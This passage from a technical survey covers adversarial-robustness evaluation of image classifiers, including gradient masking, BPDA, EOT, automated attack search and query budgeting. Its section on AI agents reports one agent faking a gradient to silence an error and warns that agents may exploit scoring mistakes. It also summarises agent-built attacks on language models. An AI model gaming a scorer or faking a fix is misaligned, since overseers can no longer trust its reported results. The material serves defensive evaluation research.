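| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradient, unlimited budget | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
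| k-winners-take-all | Unstable gradient, unreturned success, convergence, unlimited budget | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable gradient, unreturned success, convergence | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Convergence, unlimited budget | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby decisions | Convergence, unlimited budget | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
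| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradient, then transfer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Convergence, unlimited budget | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Networks trained with defensive distillation produce extreme probabilities, and computing the loss directly from the logits restored their gradient. The ensemble appeared robust only because the original attack stopped after ten steps. With 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

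The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps when the input changes slightly. The corrected attack averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points, ran for longer and returned the best point it found. The original attack had found adversarial examples for 23% of the images but failed to return them. If that means 23 of the 100 images, returning those examples would have been enough to lower robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

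APGD also failed in several cases. On the distilled network, its cross-entropy version had no useful gradient, while its DLR version succeeded on every image. On the detector based on nearby decisions, DLR failed on 68% of images and cross-entropy on 3%. DLR also did badly on deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs, because the model's scores were often almost equal, making DLR's denominator close to zero. For JPEG compression, both versions attacked a copy of the model without the compression, and many of the resulting images did not fool the full model.

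The results show that the indicators can catch known mistakes, but not how often they raise false alarms. Most of the seven evaluations were already known to be flawed, and Pintor and colleagues used the same models to choose the two thresholds. They included only two image models with sound evaluations as controls, and no indicator was positive for either.

### Six models thought to be robust

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six published CIFAR-10 defences, five from RobustBench. The unlimited-budget indicator was positive for all six, and they concluded that the robustness evaluations were unreliable. APGD failed on two to five of the ten images tested for each RobustBench model, and these models' robust accuracy at 8/255 was 47–65%. It failed on all ten images for the sixth model, whose robust accuracy was 90%.

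These failures show that APGD could not solve a problem that has a solution, but not that it missed many adversarial examples within 8/255, because searching a small box around an image is a different task from crossing most of the pixel range. The sample is also so small that four failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Later results suggest that the error is small for most models on this leaderboard. For instance, the constraint-relaxation attack usually beat AutoAttack there, but only slightly. The sixth model is more suspect because APGD never succeeded on it, even without a budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, and these results are easier to understand that way than as six failed evaluations.

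An evaluation that passes the unlimited-budget test can still overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) studied a defence that combines predictions from several noisy image resolutions and network layers. Unlimited attacks succeeded and produced images that looked like the target class. However, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack and only 11% under an attack adapted to the defence.

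Zhang and colleagues found the problem by plotting the loss on a plane through the input space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the model's random choices, so randomness was a major cause of the spikes, but a large local optimum remained.

### Quick checks

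Carlini and colleagues list several checks that compare attacks with one another:

- PGD should succeed more often than FGSM.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- Doubling the number of steps should not break more images. If it does, the attack has not converged.
- A gradient attack should beat a black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs. The tester should compare them image by image, because averages can hide the exceptions.
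- Random search should not find examples that the gradient attack missed. They suggest trying about 100 images with a few hundred thousand random points each.
- If the model is random, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the random choices.

The ballot classifiers failed the check on larger budgets. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the robust accuracy of one ResNet-20 rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255, where every pixel could take any value. A logit loss based on DLR's numerator reduced accuracy to zero at every budget tested.

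The black-box check can give different results for models trained with the same method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that Square Attack beat ten-step PGD on some TRADES-trained networks but not on others, even with identical settings. A tester therefore has to run the check on each network.

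These checks can raise false alarms. Square Attack beat APGD by two points on the adversarially trained MNIST network in AutoAttack's tests, but that network was still much more robust than an ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues describe their full checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that the adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues do not satisfy every item.

A flawed evaluation can also pass the usual checks for gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines parametric noise injection, which adds learned amounts of noise inside a network. Its developers had checked for five common signs of masking and found none. With ε = 4/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, adding noise to the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%.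 When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 noise samples per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, about six points below that of the network without noise.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for signs of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem with a known solution:

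1. Draw random points well inside the feasible set around an image, and others on its edge.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the modified network. Otherwise, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it succeeds.

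The attack had to succeed on at least 95% of the images. The tester also runs a random search with about as many queries, because a problem that random search can solve is a poor test of the attack.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, and stronger attacks broke all 13. One attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Its code let the network's normalisation layers keep updating, which changed the model during the attack. Freezing those layers and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

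The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the model had already misclassified. The test didn't reveal this error because the modified network classifies its clean images correctly by construction. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. The test can also be too strict. Four of the stronger attacks failed it despite breaking the real defence, which suggests even better attacks may exist.

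Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and the attack passed on only 60% of the images. Their own first attack had the opposite error, because it chained several stages without re-projecting onto the original budget and so allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. They fixed this and now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

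### Smooth paths do not prove robustness

A smooth loss curve and steady gradients suggest that the search is working, but they are weak evidence of the model's robustness. Durgule found similar mean losses for two networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Both networks also had smooth loss curves, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8% and 68%.

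The comparison is weaker than it seems because Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1. At that budget, the two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are unsurprising.

Durgule's gradient measurements are a better reason for caution. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 therefore had less stable gradients, despite its much higher robust accuracy at the larger budget. The study covers one small architecture and no gradient-free attack, so partial masking in that network remains possible.

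### From symptom to next action

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient computation returns an error or only zeros | A part with no derivative, or rounding caused by large logits | Use a logit loss or rescale the logits, and approximate the derivative of the faulty part |
| Tiny input changes or repeated passes change the loss by 10% or more | Randomness or a rough loss surface | Fix the random choices and test again, then average gradients |
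| The run passes through a success but returns a failure | The code returns the last point | Save and return the best point |
| The best loss is still rising, or doubling the steps breaks more images | Too few steps or a poor step size | Run longer and try APGD |
| The best loss is flat while the current loss alternates | The step is too long | Shorten the step during the run |
| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the full model | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
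| The attack fails with an unlimited budget | Steps that cannot reach far enough, a flat region or an unsuitable loss | Check the possible distance first, then change the loss or starting point |
| FGSM beats PGD | A coding error, steps too short to use the budget, or masking | Plot the loss at each step and check the step size |
| Accuracy rises with the budget | Zero gradients or settings that suit only small budgets | Try a logit loss and tune the attack at each budget |
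| Square Attack or random search breaks images that PGD misses | Masking or a loss with many local maxima | Study those images and change the loss or starting points |
| The final image exceeds the budget | The code measures changes from the wrong point | Check saved images against the originals with a separate program |
| Every check passes but most images survive | Real robustness or a failure that the checks do not cover | Plant an adversarial example and adapt the attack to the defence |

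## Repairing a search when gradients mislead

When a model's gradient is missing, noisy or useless, the tester can often keep PGD and change only line 2, which computes the gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a component that blocks the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over the model's random choices. The tester can also take the gradient from a substitute model. The step and the projection stay the same, and an image still counts as a success only if the real model misclassifies it.

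### Replacing a component in the backward pass

Many defences put a preprocessor h, such as JPEG compression, in front of an ordinary classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed BPDA for components like these, which have no useful derivative. In the simplest case, h changes the image only slightly, so BPDA treats it in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. If ℓ is the loss of the classifier without the preprocessor, line 2 of PGD becomes

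gᵗ = ∇ℓ(u, y), evaluated at u = h(xᵗ)

Suppose h rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1 and ℓ is 3u. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5, which gives a loss of 1.5. The true gradient is zero because tiny changes to the pixel don't change the rounded value. BPDA uses ℓ's slope of 3 instead and moves the pixel up. With α = 0.02, the first step reaches 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second reaches 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and raises the loss to 1.8. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step is only roughly right.

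The same method works for a layer anywhere in the network. The tester finds a differentiable function that resembles the layer and uses it only in the backward pass. The forward pass keeps the real layer, so the attack computes the gradient at values the real model produces. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the layer in both passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

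The best approximation depends on the component. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) compared three approximations using 50-step APGD. One defence used thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% when BPDA treated the encoding as the identity, 8.9% with a learned one-layer approximation and 3.7% with a learned two-layer approximation. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best, perhaps because the learned approximations overfitted.

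The identity is a poor approximation if the preprocessor changes the image a lot. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) introduced defences that exploit this weakness. Fifty rounds of BPDA cut accuracy below 5% for five of six earlier preprocessors, but accuracy stayed much higher with the new randomised ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, since a closer approximation or averaging over the randomness might still break them.

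Some preprocessors run a long optimisation, and differentiating through it can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues fix this by writing the image as x = q(z), where q is differentiable and produces only images that the preprocessor leaves unchanged. The attack then searches over z and can skip the preprocessor when it computes the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested their repaired attacks on nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

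### Averaging over random choices

If the model applies a random transformation to each input, a single gradient describes only one draw. EOT maximises the expected loss instead. The gradient of an expected value is the expected value of the gradient, so line 2 becomes an average over n draws t₁, …, t_n:

gᵗ = (1/n) Σ ∇L(t_i(xᵗ), y)

With independent draws, averaging n gradients divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many samples. Suppose one pixel's true gradient is 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4:

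| Samples per step | Noise after averaging | Chance of the right sign | Queries for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 800 |
| 16 | 1 | 84% | 3,200 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 98% | 12,800 |

The sign matters because an l∞ step moves the pixel by the full α even when the sign is wrong.

Noise also averages out over a run, so a long run of small steps can replace some of the averaging within each step. In this example, 64 steps with one sample each use as many gradients as one step with 64 samples. About 38 of the 64 steps go the right way and 26 the wrong way, for a net gain of 12 or 13 steps, while the single averaged step gains about one. This works only while the pixel stays within its limits and its true gradient keeps the same sign.

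EOT takes a lot of computation when the defence itself does. *TARO* (2026) combined BPDA and EOT to test purifiers, which use a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its attack used 50 steps with 15 samples per step, so it evaluated the defence 750 times per image. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one purifier out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation took three passes through a diffusion model. *DRIFT* gives no result for another purifier because the attack needed too much memory. A purifier without such a result is untested against this kind of attack, and its accuracy under weaker attacks may greatly overstate its robustness.

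The repairs work well on simple defences, which also need much less computation to attack. In *DRIFT*, PGD with BPDA and EOT reduced the accuracy of four JPEG-protected networks from 45–81% to zero. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. The attack used BPDA through JPEG and only two noise draws per step, and it removed most of the robustness that JPEG compression and added noise had seemed to provide.

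### Taking gradients from a substitute model

A substitute is a model that is easier to attack than the real one, such as a simplified copy. PGD runs entirely on the substitute, whereas BPDA keeps the real component in the forward pass. A substitute is therefore less faithful to the real model than BPDA is, but its loss may be much smoother.

If the substitute is random, the tester can average its loss over several draws, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does. That paper studies attackers who cannot use the real model during the search. A white-box tester has an easier task because the substitute can share almost all of the real model's layers and the tester can check every point along the path.

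### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

All these repairs matter for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence whose loss surface was full of spikes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced it in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) and reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. As further evidence, they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a chosen class. This produced pictures that people could recognise, as it often does with robust models.

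A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions that the defence makes from its different layers:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest resulting score that any layer gives it.
3. Output the kth-highest score for each class. The released code uses k = 3.

Here is a made-up example with three layers, two classes and k = 2:

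| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat after lines 1 and 2 | Dog after lines 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| CrossMax output | | | 0 | −2 |

A simple mean of the logits would favour dog, 3.33 to 3, because of layer 3. CrossMax ignores this outlier and predicts cat. But its output now depends only on the gap between the two logits in layer 1, so small changes to the other layers have no effect and their gradients are zero. When the ranking changes, the gradient jumps to another layer. This helps explain why CrossMax is hard to attack directly.

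Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with ε = 8/255. Their substitute replaced CrossMax with the mean. The first attack was 500-step PGD on the full defence, and each row marked "plus" adds a change to the attack above it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| plus gradients from the substitute | 32.6% | 22.2% |
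| plus EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| plus more steps, more EOT samples and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD with the substitute and EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| plus a larger starting radius | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| plus 1,000 steps in total | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the noise. The substitute then caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points. EOT's apparent gain of only about five points there understates its value, because the next row also raises the number of samples to as many as 100 per step. In a separate test on 32 images, APGD was much weaker with too few samples, and using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

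A 100-step APGD attack with 100 samples per step takes 10,000 gradient computations, or 20,000 queries. Using 1,000 steps multiplies both counts by ten, for a gain of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The figures are averages over ten evaluations of the same 100 images, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance.

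The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported nearly zero accuracy because of the projection error described earlier. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the largest pixel changes were about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 on the 0–255 scale after rounds one to four, respectively, and could reach 160 after 20 rounds. The table gives the corrected results.

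Fort also measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This is compatible with 13.8% for the public version, and still less than half of the original 48%. Fort also objected that some successful attacks change what people see. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of a lecture audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. Two images are too few to tell how common this is, but if it happens often, part of the measured drop would reflect a perturbation budget that is too large for such small images.

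### A differentiable front end that hides the gradient

Noise and unusual layers are visible in a model's code, but a model made only of standard differentiable parts can also mislead PGD. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, using adversarial training with a very low learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the images or the classifier's clean accuracy.

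They then ran 50-step PGD with five restarts and compared it with other attacks. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square Attack | BPDA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
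| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

PGD lowered accuracy by only one to three points, while the BPDA variant used a fifth as many steps and caused the classifier to mislabel practically every image. Because the front end is so close to the identity function, the variant drops it and takes the classifier's gradient at the original input. This is almost the same as attacking a substitute model. Athalye and colleagues noted that BPDA can also give more useful gradients on networks that are already differentiable.

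Square Attack would have exposed most of these models, but Boytsov and colleagues found a way to defeat it too, by building ensembles of three models with front ends and choosing one model at random for each query. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was still 74% under Square Attack, probably because scores from successive queries came from different models and were hard to compare. Accuracy was 70% under APGD with EOT followed by Square Attack, but 3% under the BPDA variant.

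Randomness alone did not stop PGD. When the same kind of ensemble had no front ends, PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% even without EOT, because an image that fooled one network usually fooled the other two. The defence passed both parts of the test because the front end blocked the gradient attacks and the random choice blocked Square Attack.

The gap was even larger when the classifiers had some adversarial training. One such ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under APGD with EOT and Square Attack, but only 18.2% on adversarial images computed without the front ends. AutoAttack's version for randomized models would have been weaker than this combination because it omits Square Attack. A tester should therefore try attacking the model without any component that barely changes its input, even if that component's gradient looks normal.

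### Searching for repairs automatically

Trying every combination of repair, loss and attack by hand is slow. Yao and colleagues automated much of this work in a tool called Adaptive AutoAttack. Its search space covers three kinds of choice:

- **Network changes.** The tool can remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions, or apply BPDA with one of the three approximations described above.
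- **Losses.** It can choose cross-entropy, margin, DLR or another loss, with or without a target class, computed from logits or probabilities. One option makes the image's internal features match those of an image from another class.
- **Attacks.** It can choose from eight, including FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and set their parameters.

The tool combines attacks using a small grammar, with operations to randomise the start, average the gradient over n samples, repeat an attack n times, limit its running time, and run one attack after another. For example, "repeat (randomise (EOT (APGD with DLR, 20)), 5)" means five APGD runs from random starts, with 20 gradient samples per step. Attacks in a sequence run independently, unlike those in CAA's chains, and the tool returns the first success.

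The search works as follows:

1. Run APGD with cross-entropy on versions of the network with different changes, and keep the version that gives the strongest attack on the real model.
2. Set aside the images that the chosen attacks have already broken.
3. Try 64 attacks on 100 of the remaining images, using the results so far to choose which settings to try next.
4. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack remains.
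5. Add that attack to the pool and return to line 2, stopping after three attacks.

Line 2 makes the search greedy, since each new attack only has to break images that the pool has missed. Suppose attack A breaks 60 of 100 images, B breaks 55 and C breaks 20. If A also breaks 50 of B's images but none of C's, the search picks A and then C, because C adds 20 images and B adds only five.

Line 4 is successive halving, which spends little computation on poor candidates. The search tests 64 attacks on 100 images, 16 on 200 and four on 400, for a total of 11,200 attack–image pairs. Testing all 64 on 400 images would take 25,600. The risk is that the search drops an attack that does badly on the first 100 images, even if it would have done well on the rest.

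Yao and colleagues compared Adaptive AutoAttack with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. They added BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could run on models with non-differentiable parts. On ten models, Adaptive AutoAttack found adversarial examples for a further 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. Two of the large gains depended on extra computation. The 50.8-point gain came from a pool of eight attacks, and with the usual three it was 38.1 points. On another model, the gain rose from 1.4 to 47.2 points when each attack had up to 30 seconds per image, and the final attack took 38 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for AutoAttack.

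Adaptive AutoAttack helped most with unusual defences. On one of them, most of its ten-point gain came from removing a layer that distorted the output. On five leading adversarially trained models, its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. Its final attacks ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack on these five models, but finding those attacks took 9 to 13 hours per model. With that time included, AutoAttack was faster on all five.

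For three defences, Yao and colleagues also compared the tool with attacks that people had designed and that lay outside its search space:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on confidence | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector that overconfident attacks trigger | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

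The tool came close in all three cases and did better in one, again with eight attacks. On the last defence it selected a relatively weak form of PGD, which avoided the detector because it did not make the model overconfident. But the tool can recombine only the parts people have given it, so a defence that requires a new kind of attack may still look robust.

### Attacks built by AI agents

AI agents can also write new code, so they are not limited to a fixed grammar. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 cleaner versions written for a self-study course. A defence counted as broken if the agent reduced its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

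General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that divides the work into four tasks. It gets the model running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these tasks on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively.

Most failures therefore came before the search began. Some agents could not convert complicated preprocessing code, and others rejected a correct version of a random defence because its outputs did not match exactly. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that returned the sum of the pixels as its gradient. This removed the error message but gave PGD no useful search direction. When PGD failed because of a misleading gradient, the agent never found the right repair.

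The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes stronger models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and a pool of agents broke 37% and 87%. The maximum score on the real defences may be well below 100%, because an adversarially trained model can keep more than half of its clean accuracy under every known attack. These results come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

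More recent work gives agents the broader task of designing attack algorithms that work on many models. *Claudini* (2026) applied this to language models, where the search changes discrete pieces of text. An agent started with 33 published methods and their results, then repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to plan the next one.

The agent's sixth method beat the best result from automated tuning of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials per method. Its 82nd reached a loss ten times lower than that result. The methods also worked on models the agent had not used during development. On one model trained to resist attacks, the best new method succeeded every time, while the best existing one succeeded 82% of the time.

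Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known parts, much as in Adaptive AutoAttack. The few new ideas mainly helped a stuck search escape. Access to earlier work mattered a great deal, as the agent reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library but 2.12 with only one starting method and internet access. *Claudini* argues that developers should at least run this kind of automated search before claiming a defence is robust. The argument is persuasive for language models, but the experiments did not include image classifiers.

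Agents that try to maximise a success rate may also exploit mistakes in the test. For example, the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere would have scored extremely well in an automated search, even though it exceeded the budget. *Claudini* allows a person to step in if an agent starts exploiting the scoring. For image attacks, the separate checking program that Zhang and colleagues recommend guards against such exploits, provided the agent cannot edit it.

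## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

A tester with limited computation has to decide how to divide it among longer runs, restarts, target classes and different attacks, and when to stop searching. Both decisions require measuring computation the same way for every attack.

### Counting queries

Steps are a poor measure because attacks make different numbers of model passes per step. Restarts are worse, since one restart can take twenty queries or twenty thousand. These are the queries per image when no run ends early:

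| Attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 |
| FAB, 100 steps | 300 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 runs | 100 |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 runs at each of two step sizes, plus a one-step attack | 202 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 100 EOT samples per step | 20,000 |
| Square Attack, 50 runs of 20,000 queries | 1,000,000 |

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses the label "PGD-10×5" for the 202-query attack, though a reader would expect it to mean the 100-query one. The million-query attack, whose size is hard to tell from "50 restarts", comes from an earlier test of an MNIST network that *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses for comparison.

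Fixed-step PGD can also search less than its step count suggests, because it can get caught in a cycle. Without momentum or randomness in the model, a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stopped each run as soon as this happened. In tests on 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image, stopping early left robust accuracy unchanged. It cut the total number of steps by 90–96% on eight models, by 42–46% on two and by less than 2% on the other two. On one CIFAR-10 network, the runs on surviving images lasted an average of only 35 of the 1,000 allowed steps.

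Doldo and colleagues also tried using the saved steps for new random starts, with 500 steps per image in total. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR networks. Stopping at a cycle is clearly worthwhile, but running the same attack from additional uniformly random starts found few additional adversarial examples on these models.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

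*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 queries per image. The tests covered five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with fewer implementations on ImageNet. A wrapper around the model counted every forward and backward pass. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack's code could finish without crashing but could not search further. The wrapper also kept the smallest successful change, so an earlier success still counted if the code returned only the last point.

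Attacks with a fixed radius, such as APGD, need an extra search to find the smallest radius at which they succeed. Under l∞, the benchmark started at a radius of ε = 1/255, then doubled ε after each failure and halved it after each success until it had one value that failed and one that succeeded. It then repeatedly tried the midpoint between them. It split the 2,000 queries across ten trials, about 200 each.

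The result for each image is a distance, the size of the smallest successful change. The robustness curve ρ(ε) is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose distance is greater than ε. The attack frontier is the same curve computed from the smallest distance any tested attack found for each image.

An attack's score measures how close its curve comes to the frontier. Scionis and colleagues call it the attack optimality index:

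index = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier, respectively, between 0 and ε₀. The index is 1 if the attack matches the frontier everywhere and 0 if the attack does not lower accuracy within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and two attacks find these distances:

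| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 8. With a clean accuracy of 100%, the area under a curve is the mean distance, counting anything above 8 as 8. The area is 5.25 for A, 5 for B and 4.5 for the frontier. A's index is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 4.5), or 0.79, and B's is 0.86. B has the higher index, but A is stronger at a budget of 3, where it breaks two images and B breaks one.

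### What the benchmark found

No attack in Cinà and colleagues' tests had a perfect average score, so pooling attacks could improve on any of them. Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9%, even with a search over budgets. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Some attacks scored slightly lower but ran much faster. Under l1 on ImageNet, for example, APGD scored 98.0%, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, scored 97.3% in less than a third of the time.

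Different implementations of the same attack sometimes had very different scores. On CIFAR-10, the original code for l1-APGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART scored lower because it makes five runs by default instead of one, which used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. Its low score therefore does not show that its steps are wrong.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under l∞, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR, but Cinà and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the loss. They also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. *Evaluating the Evaluators* therefore advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it.

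Doldo and colleagues' comparison with APGD may also need such an audit. Using AutoAttack's code, they found APGD 7 to 11 points weaker than fixed-step PGD on four of seven CIFAR networks, whereas Croce and Hein had found APGD stronger on most models.

### Giving the next queries to the largest gain

AttackBench scores each attack separately and gives them all the same limit. A tester who pools attacks needs to know how much each one adds to the others. Scionis and colleagues divide a shared budget of Q queries as follows:

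1. Run every attack on a set of training models and record the smallest distance found after each block of queries.
2. Start with no queries assigned to any attack.
3. Consider raising each attack's share to every higher level, from 100 to 1,000 queries in steps of 100.
4. For each possible increase, divide the gain in the pool's average index by the number of added queries.
5. Make the increase with the highest ratio, and repeat from line 3 until the budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

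Here is a made-up example with two attacks and 400 queries. Gains are in percentage points of the index.

| Round | Possible increase | Gain | Gain per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to 100 | 50 | **50** |
| 1 | A to 200 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | B to 100 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | A to 200 | 30 | **30** |
| 2 | B to 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | B to 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | B to 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | B to 200 | 16 | **8** |

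B looks nearly as good as A in the first round, but many of its finds overlap with A's, so its gain drops to 12 once A has 100 queries. In the third round, B is worth adding only if it gets 200 queries, so a rule that considered only the next 100 would have underestimated B's value.

AutoAE, an earlier method by Liu and colleagues, uses nearly the same rule at a single value of ε and counts gradient computations instead of queries. Its pool is guaranteed to break at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best pool with the same number of steps, but only for the model and images used to build it. Scionis and colleagues describe their version as a heuristic.

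### The l∞ allocation

Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to divide the budget and 13 others to test the result, with 1,000 images per model. The pool could include an ordinary run of each attack, up to five random restarts and runs towards nine wrong classes. Under l∞, the rule gave these totals:

| Attack | Runs | Q = 4,000 | Q = 8,000 | Q = 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | Ordinary | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
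| PDPGD | Ordinary | – | – | 800 |
| PDPGD | Restarts | – | – | 2,700 |
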